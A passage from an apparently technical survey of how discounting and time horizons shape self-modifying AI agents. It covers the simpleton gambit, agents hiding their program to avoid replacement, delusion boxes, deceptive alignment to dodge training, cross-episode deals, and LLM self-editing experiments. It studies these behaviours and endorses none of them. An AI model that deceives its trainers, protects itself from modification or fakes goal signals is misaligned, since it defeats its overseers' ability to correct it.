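The same bound applies to a change of horizon, so an agent with a short horizon loses little by switching to a long one in the distant future. An agent with γ = 0.5 could install a successor that acts as the agent would for twenty steps and then acts as if γ were 0.99, and it would lose at most 0.000002 in discounted reward. An agent with γ = 0.99 could lose far more by installing a successor that switched to 0.5 after twenty steps, depending on the choices that arose.

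An agent with a fixed end date loses nothing from a change that takes effect only after that date, so it will accept such a change for any gain before then. A designer can therefore easily influence what happens later. At step 1, a reward of 0.001 would persuade the agent to install a successor that switches itself off at step 11. But someone else could then persuade it to install a successor that never switches off by offering 0.002.

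Modification independence rules out such offers, but an edit can also bring a gain without any offer, for example by making the program faster.

### An agent that counts only the present step

The shortest possible horizon covers only the present step, which corresponds to γ = 0. The 2016 model excludes this case, but the value functions still make sense. The ignorant and realistic values differ only in the term multiplied by γ, which covers everything after the present step. When γ is 0, both equal the expected score of the present step. The policy that the agent installs doesn't affect that score, so the agent is indifferent to every modification, even if it predicts perfectly what its successor will do.

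The conclusion of Theorem 16 can be false for this agent. Suppose the agent leaves the machine running and earns 0.5, but also installs a successor that stops the machine at the next step. At step 2, the successor earns 0 when it could have earned 0.5. Stopping the machine is a worse choice even by the original agent's one-step standard, yet the original agent had no reason to prevent it. With a fixed end date, by contrast, the theorem remains true after that date but no longer excludes anything.

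The realistic agent refuses this successor for any positive γ, but only weakly when γ is close to 0. With γ = 0.01, the agent loses only about 0.005 in value by accepting a successor that stops the machine for good, so a slightly larger reward at the present step would make it accept.

A one-step agent neither plans to extend its horizon nor tries to protect it, but a hedonistic agent with the same horizon wants to modify itself.

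### Horizons that reset

Some agents work in episodes and count only the rewards of the current one. If each episode lasts ten steps, the agent counts rewards up to step 10 during the first episode and up to step 20 during the second:

$$d^k_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if steps } k \text{ and } t \text{ are in the same episode,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

These weights fail Lattimore and Hutter's test for time consistency. At step 1, the agent gives steps 11 to 20 a weight of 0, but at step 11 it gives them a weight of 1, so its weights at step 11 are not a multiple of its weights at step 1.

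Yet the agent in the first episode loses nothing from this inconsistency. Its weights stay the same until step 10, so it carries out the plan it made at step 1. After that, the weights change only for steps it never counted. In Lattimore and Hutter's collecting example, the episodic agent plans to collect at step 10 and does so. Unlike an agent with a moving horizon, it therefore has no reason to freeze its weights.

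The agent has no reason to keep the reset either. At step 10, it chooses the policy that will run the second episode. That policy can count steps 11 to 20, every later episode, or nothing, and all three options are worth the same under the agent's present weights. The reset survives if the agent changes only for a strict gain, but it may not survive under other tie-breaking rules.

The agent can lose a great deal in later episodes. Suppose that at step 10 it can earn 0.6 instead of 0.5 by running the machine without oil, which destroys the machine. The agent takes this option for the extra 0.1. With a working machine, it could have started the overhaul at step 11 and earned 8 in the second episode, but now it earns nothing.

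Using a new machine for every episode would prevent this loss, but an edit to the agent's program could still carry over to the next episode. A designer who wants each episode to be separate must therefore restore the program as well as the environment.

### The simpleton gambit

An agent may also give up its future self for reward within its horizon. In the simpleton gambit, Orseau and Ring imagine a trusted scientist who offers an operation that brings permanent happiness but leaves the patient "as intelligent as a stone".

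Everitt and colleagues regard the value function of Orseau and Ring's self-modifying agents as equivalent to their own realistic value function. Orseau and Ring argue that, without the gambit, such an agent chooses optimally and may never need to modify itself. In the gambit, the environment can read the agent's program and reward the agent for changing it. Everitt and colleagues' Theorem 16 excludes this possibility by assuming modification independence.

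Orseau and Ring compare four kinds of agent, each with its own horizon, and add a survival agent. They support their conclusions with arguments rather than full proofs.

| Agent | What it scores | Which steps count | Response to the gambit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | the latest reward | all steps up to m ahead, equally | accepts if it is confident enough that the offer is genuine |
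| Goal-seeking | 1 when it reaches its goal, which can happen only once | all steps, each with half the weight of the one before | accepts for some goals |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 for each correct prediction | all steps up to m ahead, equally | accepts if it knows its environment; unclear if it must learn |
| Knowledge-seeking | how far it has narrowed down the possible environments | only the step exactly m ahead | accepts |
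| Survival | 1 while its program is unchanged | all steps up to m ahead, equally | never accepts |

The reinforcement-learning agent's decision depends on the probability p that the offer is genuine. If it accepts a genuine offer, it receives a reward of 1 at every step, so accepting is worth at least mp. Suppose that refusing a genuine offer leaves it with an average reward of r̄. If the offer is false, refusing could bring at most 1 per step. Refusing is therefore worth at most m(1 − p) + mr̄p, and the agent certainly accepts if

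$$mp > m(1-p) + m\bar r p, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that otherwise averages 0.5 accepts if it is more than about 67 per cent sure of the offer, while one that averages 0.9 must be more than about 91 per cent sure. The horizon length m cancels, so by this calculation an agent needs the same confidence whether it looks ten steps ahead or a thousand. The number of remaining steps matters more in Heinisch's version, where the benefit of accepting comes later.

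#### When the reward runs out

The horizon matters again if the reward doesn't last. Suppose an agent that earns 0.5 per step receives a genuine offer of 1 per step for a limited time, followed by nothing. An agent that looks ten steps ahead accepts if the reward lasts at least six steps, since 6 is more than the 5 it would otherwise earn. An agent that looks a hundred steps ahead needs it to last at least 51. A geometric agent accepts if the reward lasts long enough to cover more than half of the total weight, which takes 2 steps for γ = 0.5, 7 for γ = 0.9 and 69 for γ = 0.99.

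An agent with a moving horizon would later regret the exchange if it could still make choices. When it accepts six steps of reward at step 1, it counts only four worthless steps after them, because its horizon is ten steps. At step 7, an unmodified agent would count ten more steps and expect a reward of 5 from them, but the simpleton gets nothing and can't change back.

#### The other agents

The goal-seeking agent accepts the modification if modifying itself is the only way to reach its goal. If it must first learn about its environment, it tries other methods until their repeated failure makes self-modification the most promising option. Since it can reach the goal only once, it loses nothing by being a simpleton afterwards.

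The prediction-seeking agent's environment becomes easy to predict if the agent accepts an offer to become a simpleton. An agent that already knows this accepts at once, but a learning agent may not, because by the time it has learned enough to trust the offer, it may also have learned to predict the environment well without becoming a simpleton.

The knowledge-seeking agent gets the opposite offer. Its environment becomes complex and informative if it accepts and stays simple if it refuses. Because this agent counts only the step exactly m ahead, it doesn't care when it learns something, as long as it knows it by then. An experiment it could run at any time is worth as much tomorrow as today, so an agent that breaks ties in favor of waiting could postpone the experiment forever.

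Orseau and Ring had trouble deciding how to measure the damage the gambit does. The usual test of a learning agent compares its choices with those of a fully informed agent that has the same history. If the learning agent turns itself into a simpleton at the first step, the informed agent must do the same to share its history. The two then always agree, so by this test the simpleton makes no mistakes. Orseau and Ring therefore compare the modified agent with one that keeps its program. By that standard, they argue, the reinforcement-learning agent can't be optimal in every environment. It loses if it always refuses and the offer is genuine, but if it ever accepts, it may be tricked, and LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* notes that it can then take no further action to improve its situation.

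### When the environment can rewrite the agent

In their companion paper, Ring and Orseau also let the environment change the agent's program. This makes the agent mortal in the sense that the environment may replace it with a program that no longer pursues its goal. The four agents have the same horizons as before, and how much each will do to protect itself depends on how much of its horizon is left.

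Suppose the agent earns 1 per step, but the environment will replace it with a simpleton that earns nothing unless the agent spends the present step hiding its program. The agent earns nothing while hiding. With n steps left, counting the present one, it earns n − 1 in total if it hides and 1 if it does not, so hiding earns more only if n is greater than 2. An agent with an end date of 10 hides at step 8, is indifferent at step 9, and lets the environment replace it at step 10. An agent with a moving horizon of three or more steps would always hide.

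Self-protection can also stop an agent from learning. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that responds to a certain action by deleting the survival agent's program for one step and then restoring it. Once the agent is sufficiently sure of this, it never takes that action again, so it will not find out if the action later becomes harmless.

A short horizon makes deception attractive to the goal-seeking agent. It can use a delusion box to produce the observations that count as reaching its goal, without reaching it in the world. Suppose using the box takes three steps and actually reaching the goal takes ten. Because each step has half the weight of the one before, Ring and Orseau's argument implies that the agent will use the box if it assigns a probability of more than $2^{-7}$, or about 0.8 per cent, to the box's existence. If each step had 0.99 times the weight of the one before, the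 threshold would be about 93 per cent.

The goal can be reached only once, so nothing after the agent satisfies it has any value to the agent. The delusion box therefore moves the end of the agent's horizon from step 10 to step 3. From step 4 onward, the agent is indifferent to what it does and to which program replaces it, although the goal its designer intended is still unmet.

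## How errors in choice erode a short horizon

An agent that discounts heavily will accept a disastrous distant future in exchange for a tiny immediate gain. If it sometimes chooses an option slightly worse than the best one, it may accept the same future for no gain at all. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak work out how much such an agent can lose. They start from the model in which each action specifies the next policy, and make the agent imperfect in one of four ways.

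| Agent | What is wrong with it | Largest loss at step t |
|---|---|---|
| ε-optimizer | its choice may be worth up to ε less than the best one | ε/γ^(t−1), but never more than 1/(1 − γ) |
| ε-misaligned | its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step | 2ε/(1 − γ) |
| ε-ignorant | its probabilities for the next percept are wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) |
| Impatient | its discount factor γ is below the correct factor γ\* | depends only on γ and γ\* |

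The last three agents choose perfectly by a faulty standard. Only the ε-optimizer makes faulty choices, and only its loss grows with time.

Tětek and colleagues measure the loss at step t as the value the original policy would obtain from the situation the agent has reached, minus the value the current policy will obtain from there. They don't discount the result back to step 1, so a loss of 1 at step 50 counts as 1. Rewards lost at earlier steps don't count, because no policy could recover them.

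### A tolerance that grows with time

Theorem 7 of the paper gives the bound for the ε-optimizer. It assumes that the agent's first action, including the successor it installs, is worth at most ε less than the best available action. Suppose that the policy in force at step t falls short by δ on average, measured at step t. From step 1, this shortfall has a weight of γ^(t−1), so it takes γ^(t−1)δ off the value of the first action. That can't be more than ε, which means that

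$$\delta \le \frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}}.$$

The loss also can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), the most any policy could collect from step t onward. When ε = 0, the bound is zero at every step, which agrees with Theorem 16 of Everitt and colleagues.

To see how an agent can lose this much, suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 per step while it runs and nothing once it stops. An agent with γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01 leaves it running but starts a chain of successors, the last of which stops the machine for good at step 9. Judged from step 1, this plan loses 0.5⁸ × 2, or about 0.008, which is within the agent's tolerance. Judged from step 9, it loses 2, which is all the remaining reward. Tětek and colleagues use this kind of chain to prove that the worst-case loss is at least γ times the bound.

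The table shows the bound for ε = 0.01.

| γ | Most the agent can collect | Largest loss at step 5 | At step 20 | At step 50 | Cap reached by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.16 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.015 | 0.074 | 1.7 | 67 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 918 |

Once the loss reaches the cap, the theorem no longer excludes any behaviour. The shorter the horizon, the sooner this happens.

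Tětek and colleagues warn against comparing losses across discount factors without relating them to the maximum each agent could collect. An ε of 0.01 is 0.5 per cent of that maximum for γ = 0.5 but only 0.01 per cent for γ = 0.99, so the table's comparison is biased towards the patient agent. If each agent's tolerance is instead 0.5 per cent of its own maximum, the three guarantees are empty by steps 9, 52 and 529. More patient agents still keep their guarantees for longer, in each case for roughly five times the agent's quasi-horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps.

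A short horizon reduces the harm from some kinds of error. With ε = 0.01, the ignorant agent can lose about 2 per cent of the maximum when γ is 0.5, 17 per cent when it is 0.9 and over 99 per cent when it is 0.99. The loss grows with γ because small errors in predicting each step compound, and a patient agent relies on longer predictions.

### What the tolerance does to a horizon

The theorem of Tětek and colleagues covers successors with a different horizon, though they do not discuss changes of horizon. An agent with γ = 0.5 might face the earlier choice between 0.6 now and 0.9 one step later at every second step. By that agent's measure, a successor that acted as if γ were 0.9 would lose a total of 0.2, counted from the first choice affected. If that choice is five steps away, the present loss is 0.2 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.006. An agent with a tolerance of 0.01 may therefore install a successor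 that keeps the short horizon for five steps and then drops it.

An agent with γ = 0.99 can lose its horizon in the same way, but much later. A successor that acted as if γ were 0.5 would reduce the agent's value by about 14.6 if the first affected choice were immediate. That choice must be at least 726 steps away for the loss to fall below 0.01.

The theorem limits the size of a loss but not the kind of change that causes it. The successor may have a longer or shorter horizon, or may stop pursuing the original goals. But a long horizon, once it appears, is harder to lose than a short one. If the successor with γ = 0.99 is also a realistic agent with a tolerance of 0.01, it can give up its long horizon only through changes hundreds of steps away, whereas its predecessor could give up its short one within a few steps. If edits within the tolerance happened at random, this difference alone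 could leave more agents with long horizons than with short ones.

If the agent has an end date and does not discount, however, its horizon does not wear away before that date. The proof of Theorem 7 needs only the weight that the first agent gives to step t, so we can replace γ^(t−1) with any other weight. If the agent gives every step up to step 10 a weight of 1 and later steps a weight of 0, the largest loss stays at ε through step 10 and has no limit after that. Tětek and colleagues list the undiscounted case with finite time as a subject for future work.

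### An agent with the wrong discount factor

The impatient agent can lose a great deal, but its loss does not grow. Suppose the correct discount factor is 0.9 and the agent's is 0.5. The agent can take either 1 now and nothing afterwards, or nothing now and 1 at every later step. By its own factor, both options are worth 1, so it may take the first. By the correct factor, they are worth 1 and 9, so taking the first loses 8.

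By Theorem 13 of the same paper, this is the worst that can happen with these two factors. In general the loss is at most

$$\frac{x(1+\gamma^*) - 1}{1-\gamma^*} \;-\; \frac{x(1+\gamma-\gamma^{1-k})}{1-\gamma}, \qquad x = (\gamma^*)^{k-1}, \qquad k = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\log_2 (1/\gamma)} \right\rceil .$$

Here k is the number of steps, rounded up, that hold half of the agent's total weight, and x is the weight of the k-th step under the correct factor. In the worst case, the agent takes everything it can get in about the first k steps and gives up everything later. If the correct factor is 0.99, an agent with γ = 0.9 can lose about 87 out of 100, and one with γ = 0.5 can lose 98.

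The formula doesn't contain t, and it is the same whether or not the agent can modify itself. An agent that chooses perfectly installs only successors whose choices are best by its present factor, so at step 1,000 it still acts on the wrong factor and the wrong horizon.

Tětek and colleagues measure loss in a way that makes this agent look slightly better than it is. After it has taken the 1 and given up the rest, no policy can collect anything more, so the measured loss from step 2 onward is zero even though the agent can no longer get the 8.

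A wrong horizon can also change an agent's attitude to risk. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) considers agents with a limited budget, which may not survive to the end of their task. These agents tend to seek risk when the horizon is short and become neutral or averse to it when the horizon is long. In one example, the agent chooses a risky action with a horizon of 100 steps but not with one of 200. If a person cares about the longer period but gives the agent the shorter horizon, the agent may therefore take risks that the person would not want.

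### How serious is the loss?

Theorem 7 describes the worst case, in which an ε-optimizer uses its whole tolerance on one distant disaster. The theorem doesn't show that this is likely, and Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent will perform this badly. They suspect that more realistic models of error would lead to similar growth over time, but they haven't proved it. They also assume that the agent can make any modification at any step, although they argue that an agent in a complex environment might be able to do nearly the same over a longer period.

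Whether the loss matters depends on why the agent discounts. By its own standard, the first agent loses at most ε through its choice, even counting everything that later goes wrong. If its designer also cares little about the later steps, the loss is not a concern. Tětek and colleagues have in mind a designer who cares about the long term but discounts for practical reasons, such as planning far ahead taking too much computation. That designer can build a short-horizon agent more easily, but its later behaviour is harder to guarantee.

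The bound also applies only to the average loss over what the agent might observe. An agent with γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01 could install a successor that acts well until it sees a percept that has a 0.5 per cent chance of occurring at step 1, after which it earns nothing for ever. The expected loss at step 1 is 0.005, which is below ε. But if the percept occurs, the agent loses everything from step 2, long before the bound on the average loss reaches its cap.

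The theorem assumes only that the first choice is within ε of the best. If every later policy also had to choose within ε, measured at its own step, the loss could never exceed ε. The chain that stops the machine breaks this stricter rule at step 2, where the plan already loses about 0.016. An overseer who could check each successor by the original utility function and discount factor, at the time it acts, would catch the problem early. Restoring the original policy would then help, because it loses at most ε wherever that policy is still an ε-optimizer and may recover much more.

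*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) proposes a check for systems that repeatedly replace themselves with improved versions. The designer limits an error rate for the whole run before it starts. Each version's score is its average performance on a range of tasks, not discounted by date. A bad version accepted in the last round therefore counts as much as one accepted in the first, which removes the source of growth in Theorem 7.

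### When the agent can't tell what an edit will do

All these theorems assume that the agent knows how each modification will change its behaviour. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, show that no program can always judge this correctly. They consider a gate, a program that compares a proposed successor with the current agent and always returns a verdict. For any gate, someone could write a successor that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected, so the gate's verdict on that successor is wrong either way.

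The gate can avoid this problem by running each candidate for a limited time and judging only what it does within the limit. But then the score leaves out anything the candidate would do after the limit. In one construction, a program solves ten tasks correctly but takes too long on all of them, so the gate gives it a score of 0. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task and makes it fail another. After five updates, the gate's score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve given enough time has fallen from ten to five.

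The gate makes no mistakes by its own measure and needs no tolerance for error. Losses beyond its time limit count for nothing, so the limit has the same effect as an end date in the agent's utility function, although it is not a discount factor. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically re-evaluating the program with a longer limit.

Some edits make the agent worse at learning. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proves that, for agents that can change the family of models they learn from, a standard guarantee of learning from limited data survives only if all the families the agent could reach, taken together, have a limited capacity to fit arbitrary patterns. A larger family may improve performance now but leave the agent unable to learn reliably from later data. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* adds that such edits can also weaken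 people's ability to correct the agent later. Neither paper is about horizons, but an agent whose horizon ends before it next needs to learn has no reason to avoid these edits, even if it predicts their effects perfectly.

An agent might also learn to predict its own behaviour. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an agent that treats itself as part of the universe it predicts. It plans one step ahead and uses its model of itself to predict what it will do afterwards. Its horizon is longer than one step because it also counts the rewards that come after the next one, but its estimate of those later rewards is only as good as its predictions about itself.

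#### Salib's argument against self-improvement

An agent that knows it can't predict its successor may decide not to create one. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a more capable successor threatens the AI that creates it for the same reasons a more capable AI threatens people. The successor may have different goals, and it will be better at pursuing them.

Salib argues that giving the successor the same training objective doesn't solve the problem, because an AI may learn goals that differ from its objective. In his example, an AI trained to make paper clips comes to value bending metal. It trains a successor with the same objective, but the successor discovers casting and comes to value that instead. The successor makes more paper clips but fails by the first AI's goals. The first AI can't simply copy its goals either, because they are spread over billions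 of parameters that nobody knows how to interpret. Even an exact copy may be a rival if the goal is "the metal that I bend".

Salib expects AI systems to recognise this danger first, then become able to improve themselves, and only later become able to control what their successors want. He therefore predicts that AI improvement will pause at roughly human-level ability, provided the AI systems get to decide. He ranks the difficulty of these problems mainly by how they overlap and by the fact that most people can understand the danger but nobody has solved it. He excludes systems with no model of their own goals, which could help improve AI without noticing any threat to themselves.

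Salib doesn't discuss time horizons, but his argument is weaker for an agent with a short one. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step and could install a successor that would earn 0.6. There is a 25 per cent chance that the successor has other goals and will cooperate for only five steps, then earn the agent nothing. If the agent weights the next N steps equally and N is more than five, it expects 0.5N if it declines and 0.45N + 0.75 if it accepts, so it accepts if N is less than 15. If N is five or less, it sees no risk, because the successor would cooperate for the whole horizon. An agent that discounts geometrically accepts if its discount factor γ is below about 0.92.

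The horizon matters because of the delay. If a successor with other goals stopped cooperating at once, every agent, whatever its horizon, would decline when the chance of this was more than one in six.

The agent may also be unsure whether an upgrade will preserve its horizon. In the recurring choice between 0.6 and 0.9, suppose there is an even chance that the upgrade turns an agent with γ = 0.5 into one that waits. The expected loss is 0.1, so any upgrade that gains the agent more than 0.1 is worth the risk. For an agent with γ = 0.99 that might become one with γ = 0.5, the expected loss is about 7.3, so the agent will refuse most upgrades it can't check. The caution that Salib describes therefore protects a long horizon far better than a short one.

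## What the results say about short horizons imposed by training

In the formal models, a designer sets the agent's time weights directly. Developers of neural networks can only choose which rewards the training procedure counts when it adjusts the network, and hope the network learns a matching time horizon.

A system has *episodic myopia* if it cares only about the current training episode. *Non-myopia stories*, a 2023 forum post, explains why developers might want this. A system that cares about later episodes has a motive to influence its own training. It might behave well only to keep training from changing its goals, which researchers call deceptive alignment. It might avoid a behaviour that it doesn't want training to reinforce. If developers repeatedly make two systems debate each other, each might go easy on the other, expecting the same in return later. All these strategies give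 up reward in the current episode for a later benefit.

*Open Problems with Myopia* reduces the problem to a button that gives an agent a reward of 1 in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that refrains from pressing it accepts less now for more later, as a deceptive system does. An agent that counts only the current episode presses the button. An agent that gives the next episode a weight of γ presses it only if 10γ < 1, which means γ must be below 0.1. An agent that halves the weight of each successive episode has a γ of 0.5, so it would refrain.

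The same post distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition. Training that rewards only the present episode may produce a system that thinks only about that episode, but it isn't guaranteed to.

### Two meanings of myopia

Researchers use "myopia" in a broad and a narrow sense. In the broad sense, an agent is myopic if its decisions at different times don't all follow the same set of time weights, which is the inconsistency that Lattimore and Hutter describe. In the narrow sense, called absolute myopia, the agent chooses each action only for the next reward.

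Whether an agent is myopic in the broad sense depends little on how far ahead it looks. An agent with γ = 0.01 barely looks past the present step, but its weights are consistent, so it is not myopic in this sense. A hyperbolic agent is myopic even though it gives some weight to the next century. An agent with absolute myopia has a moving horizon of one step, so its weights are also inconsistent, but it gains nothing by freezing them.

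Even absolute myopia may not prevent manipulation. Suppose a system's whole score depends on one forecast of whether a bank will fail. If publishing a forecast of failure would cause a run that makes the bank fail, the system can get the full score by forecasting failure, without considering any later reward.

Some researchers therefore want an objective that depends only on the system's output, not on what the output causes. For example, a system might try to write what a person would have written. By contrast, a system that valued its own experiences might gather resources to run simulations of itself having them. The restriction is hard to state exactly, because we can turn any goal about the world into a goal about outputs by scoring each output by its expected effects. So the system must be able to evaluate the objective without considering those effects.

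*Open Problems with Myopia* also points out that an agent could myopically pursue the goal of not pressing the button, and that any sequence of actions fits some myopic utility function. Knowing that a system is myopic is therefore never enough to show that it is safe.

### What each imposed limit would become

Suppose training produced a realistic agent with exactly the horizon its developers wanted, and the agent could then edit itself. The table shows what the formal definitions imply in this case.

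| Imposed limit | Agent's reason to keep it | How the agent could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date | A successor with a later date may do worse before the present one | From the end date on, all successors have equal value |
| Reset after each episode | A successor with a longer scope may do worse in this episode | At the end of an episode, a successor that never resets has equal value |
| Heavy discounting | A more patient successor may choose worse by the present weights | A small error or a small immediate gain can outweigh a distant loss |
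| One-step reward | None | All successors have equal value from the start |

A hedonistic agent would replace its utility function under any of these limits if the edit paid off at once.

A system that gives later episodes no weight has no motive to influence later training, but it also has no motive to ensure that its successor in those episodes is myopic. Developers who want the short horizon to last must therefore maintain it themselves.

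Ordinary training partly does this, because the training procedure determines the next version of the network. The formal results apply more directly to a system that can rewrite its standing instructions, leave notes for its later runs, or train its own successor.

### Whether a trained network meets the conditions

The table assumes an agent that has an explicit goal with time weights, foresees what an edit will do, and judges the result by its present goals. A trained network may lack any of these properties.

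A developer's discount factor is a number in the training program, and nothing copies it into the network. In the comments on *Non-myopia stories*, one reader argues that rewarding a system for collecting stamps would make it repeat behaviours that produced stamps in the past, perhaps without ever comparing actions by how many stamps it expects from them. A defender of planning replies that a system that plans can adapt before it suffers a loss, so training will favour planning. The sceptic answers that planning wins only if the system's predictions are accurate enough, nothing in the environment exploits its errors, and no simpler rule does better with the same computation. The defender says that these conditions are equally a problem for systems that don't plan, and cites AlphaZero and MuZero, game-playing programs that plan and outperform those that don't.

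If the sceptic is right, the network may have no time weights to preserve. It would resemble an ignorant agent, because it wouldn't consider how an edit changes its later behaviour, so its apparent horizon could survive or disappear by accident.

A network that pursues reward may not be hedonistic, although Everitt and colleagues expect reinforcement learners to be. OpenAI points out that a system may seek its grader's approval either as an end in itself or to protect another objective, for example by avoiding modification. In the second case, the system judges changes by its present goals, as a realistic agent does. It must also care about what happens after the next adjustment, so it isn't episodically myopic.

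Even a system that values approval for its own sake need not be hedonistic. Given the chance to edit itself to value something easier to get, a hedonistic system would do so, but a realistic one would decline because it would expect to get less approval afterward. The two may earn identical rewards in training if neither gets that chance.

#### How long is an episode?

A time horizon limited to the current episode also depends on what the system takes the episode to be. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current action. Under this definition, doing a task and checking the work are different episodes if developers reward the system separately for each, while several conversations form a single episode if developers give one reward for their combined result.

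A system might instead care only about the return on its current action, which is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. If training gives a single reward at the end of an episode and doesn't discount it, every action in the episode has the same return. A system that cares about the whole episode then behaves the same way in training as one that cares only about the return on its current action, so developers can't tell from that behaviour which one they have.

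An episode can also become longer without any edit. Suppose a system trains on ten-step episodes and then treats a thousand-step deployment as one episode. In the machine example, it would start the overhaul at step 8, which it would not have done in training. Its rule is still to count the current episode, and a realistic agent that protected the rule perfectly would also protect its new, longer scope. Redwood Research considers episode length a key safety question because seizing power takes many actions, and a short episode may leave no time for them.

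### Longer scopes without self-rewriting

A myopic training procedure might directly produce a system with a long horizon. *Non-myopia stories* suggests that training may favour simple goals and that "maximize stamps indefinitely" is simpler than a goal that specifies a closing time. A language model might also acquire a long horizon by imitating people, who plan years ahead.

Selection among whole systems could have the same effect. In the post's example, developers train a hundred stamp collectors and adjust each one every ten days according to its recent results. Every fifty days they also replace the fifty worst with copies of the fifty best. If a collector gives up 5 stamps in one ten-day period to gain 20 in the next, the ten-day adjustments discourage this, but the copying favours it because the collector ends up with 15 more stamps.

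The post cites experiments in which David Krueger and colleagues found that adding an outer selection step sometimes made systems non-myopic. A reader adds that one of their Q-learning agents sometimes acted non-myopically without that step. Developers who try several training setups and keep the most successful one may be applying a weak form of the same selection.

Richard Ngo's argument, as the post presents it, is that a reward may depend on a person's estimate of long-term consequences. Suppose a programmer rewards an AI for each new software feature based on how many users the programmer expects the feature to attract. The AI may learn to forecast user growth and choose features that increase it, even though each episode ends when the programmer gives a score.

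This argument applies to *MONA* (2025), which proposes optimising each action only for its own immediate reward and relying on an overseer's approval for foresight. The agent doesn't sacrifice reward at one step to get more at another, but it may still learn to make long-term plans because the overseer approves of them. Its reward depends on what the overseer expects rather than what later happens, so a benefit the overseer doesn't foresee earns it nothing extra.

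Evan Hubinger argues that training might lengthen a system's horizon because deception earns more reward. Suppose the developers reward stamps of every colour, but the system cares only about blue ones. A myopic system collects only the blue stamps, 40 a day. A system that cares about blue stamps indefinitely might collect 100 stamps of all colours a day during training to avoid being modified, then pursue blue ones afterwards. It would be rewarded for 60 more stamps a day, so training would reinforce the longer horizon.

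Training could instead correct the system's goal, which would earn the same reward. *Non-myopia stories* replies that it may be easier to lengthen the network's horizon than to teach it a complex objective, but this is a conjecture about how networks store goals. One reader ranked the post's six explanations by likelihood, with simplicity first and deception fifth, and the author found the ranking reasonable.

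An agent can also act for the future while its horizon stays short. For example, a person might offer the stamp collector stamps today in return for ensuring that the person receives money tomorrow. Uncertainty about the date can have a similar effect. Suppose pressing a button gives an agent 1 point but takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000, including the one pressing it if that step has already passed. An agent that doesn't know the date won't press the button if it thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that step 1,000 has passed.

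#### Paying an earlier agent

*Open Problems with Myopia* describes an agent that can press STOP or DEFERENCE. STOP gives it a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while DEFERENCE gives it −1 and gives the previous episode's agent 10. An agent that counts only its own reward might still press DEFERENCE, even though STOP gives it more. It might reason that the previous agent could predict its choice, and would have ended the environment before it existed unless it was going to defer.

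To see whether this depends on the agent's decision theory, we can leave out the STOP button and let the agent either pay 1 or do nothing. An agent that follows causal decision theory judges an action by its effects. Paying benefits only an agent it doesn't care about, so it does nothing.

Under functional and updateless decision theory, an agent should pay if the agents in all episodes reason the same way, because it evaluates the shared rule that produces every agent's choice. If the rule is to pay, an agent loses 1 and receives 10 from its successor, for a net gain of 9, compared with 0 if the rule is not to pay. An agent that treats its choice only as evidence about its successor's choice pays if doing so raises the successor's probability of paying by more than 10 percentage points.

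Whether the agent itself pays depends on its decision theory, but a causal agent that can edit its successor has a motive to install one that will pay. It then receives 10 without paying anything itself. *Open Problems with Myopia* also predicts that causal agents will modify themselves to accept such deals. In the 2016 model, by contrast, a one-step agent has no reason to prefer any successor, because no later action in that model can change an earlier agent's reward.

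Training that reinforces each action by the reward of its own episode discourages an agent from accepting deals that lower its reward in that episode. A commenter on the post expects ordinary policy-gradient training, which works this way, to discourage deference in relevant environments. Selection among whole systems might encourage cooperation instead. The commenter also thinks it would be hard to guarantee that a system won't edit itself to accept such deals.

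### Evidence from language models

*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) tested two tendencies that might make a language model abandon its alignment. The first is to step back from a plan whenever fresh thinking would change what to do next, and the second is to change its own preferences after examining them. A model with both might reconsider a goal that its developers wanted it to keep.

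In the first experiment, the researchers told GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to start solving quadratic equations by factoring and to switch to the quadratic formula only if necessary. They interrupted the work at intervals and asked whether the model should change its approach. GPT-4 became more likely to say yes shortly before it switched, but GPT-3.5-turbo did not. In another experiment, four models had to find the best of three options with noisy payouts. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, but none of the GPT-4 variants did best in every setting.

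The experiment closest to self-modification used cards from the game *Dominion*. Lucassen and colleagues asked each model to choose between pairs of cards and looked for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. GPT-4 had fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers showed GPT-4 a cycle and asked whether it wanted to remove the cycle, it said yes every time, under all six versions of the question. An agent that freezes inconsistent time weights also removes a conflict among its preferences, but this experiment included no time weights. The models also only said what they wanted, and had no means of changing themselves.

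Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models modify themselves in a limited way. Each model started with an empty system prompt (the instructions a model reads before a conversation). It could draft a new prompt, test it in conversations, adopt it, and then repeat or stop. Across 54 runs in total, both Claude models always decided to stop, while GPT-4o stopped in only one of its nine runs and went through 101 versions in another. Honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing in the prompts of all six models. However, Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, which may differ from how the models behaved.

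Stroganov also checked whether edits improved the models' answers. He generated one answer with the old prompt and one with the new, then had the model judge them under the old prompt. He counted a preference only if it stayed the same when he reversed the order of the answers. This resembles the standard in Theorem 16, which uses the original goals to compare a successor's choices with the original policy's.

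| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
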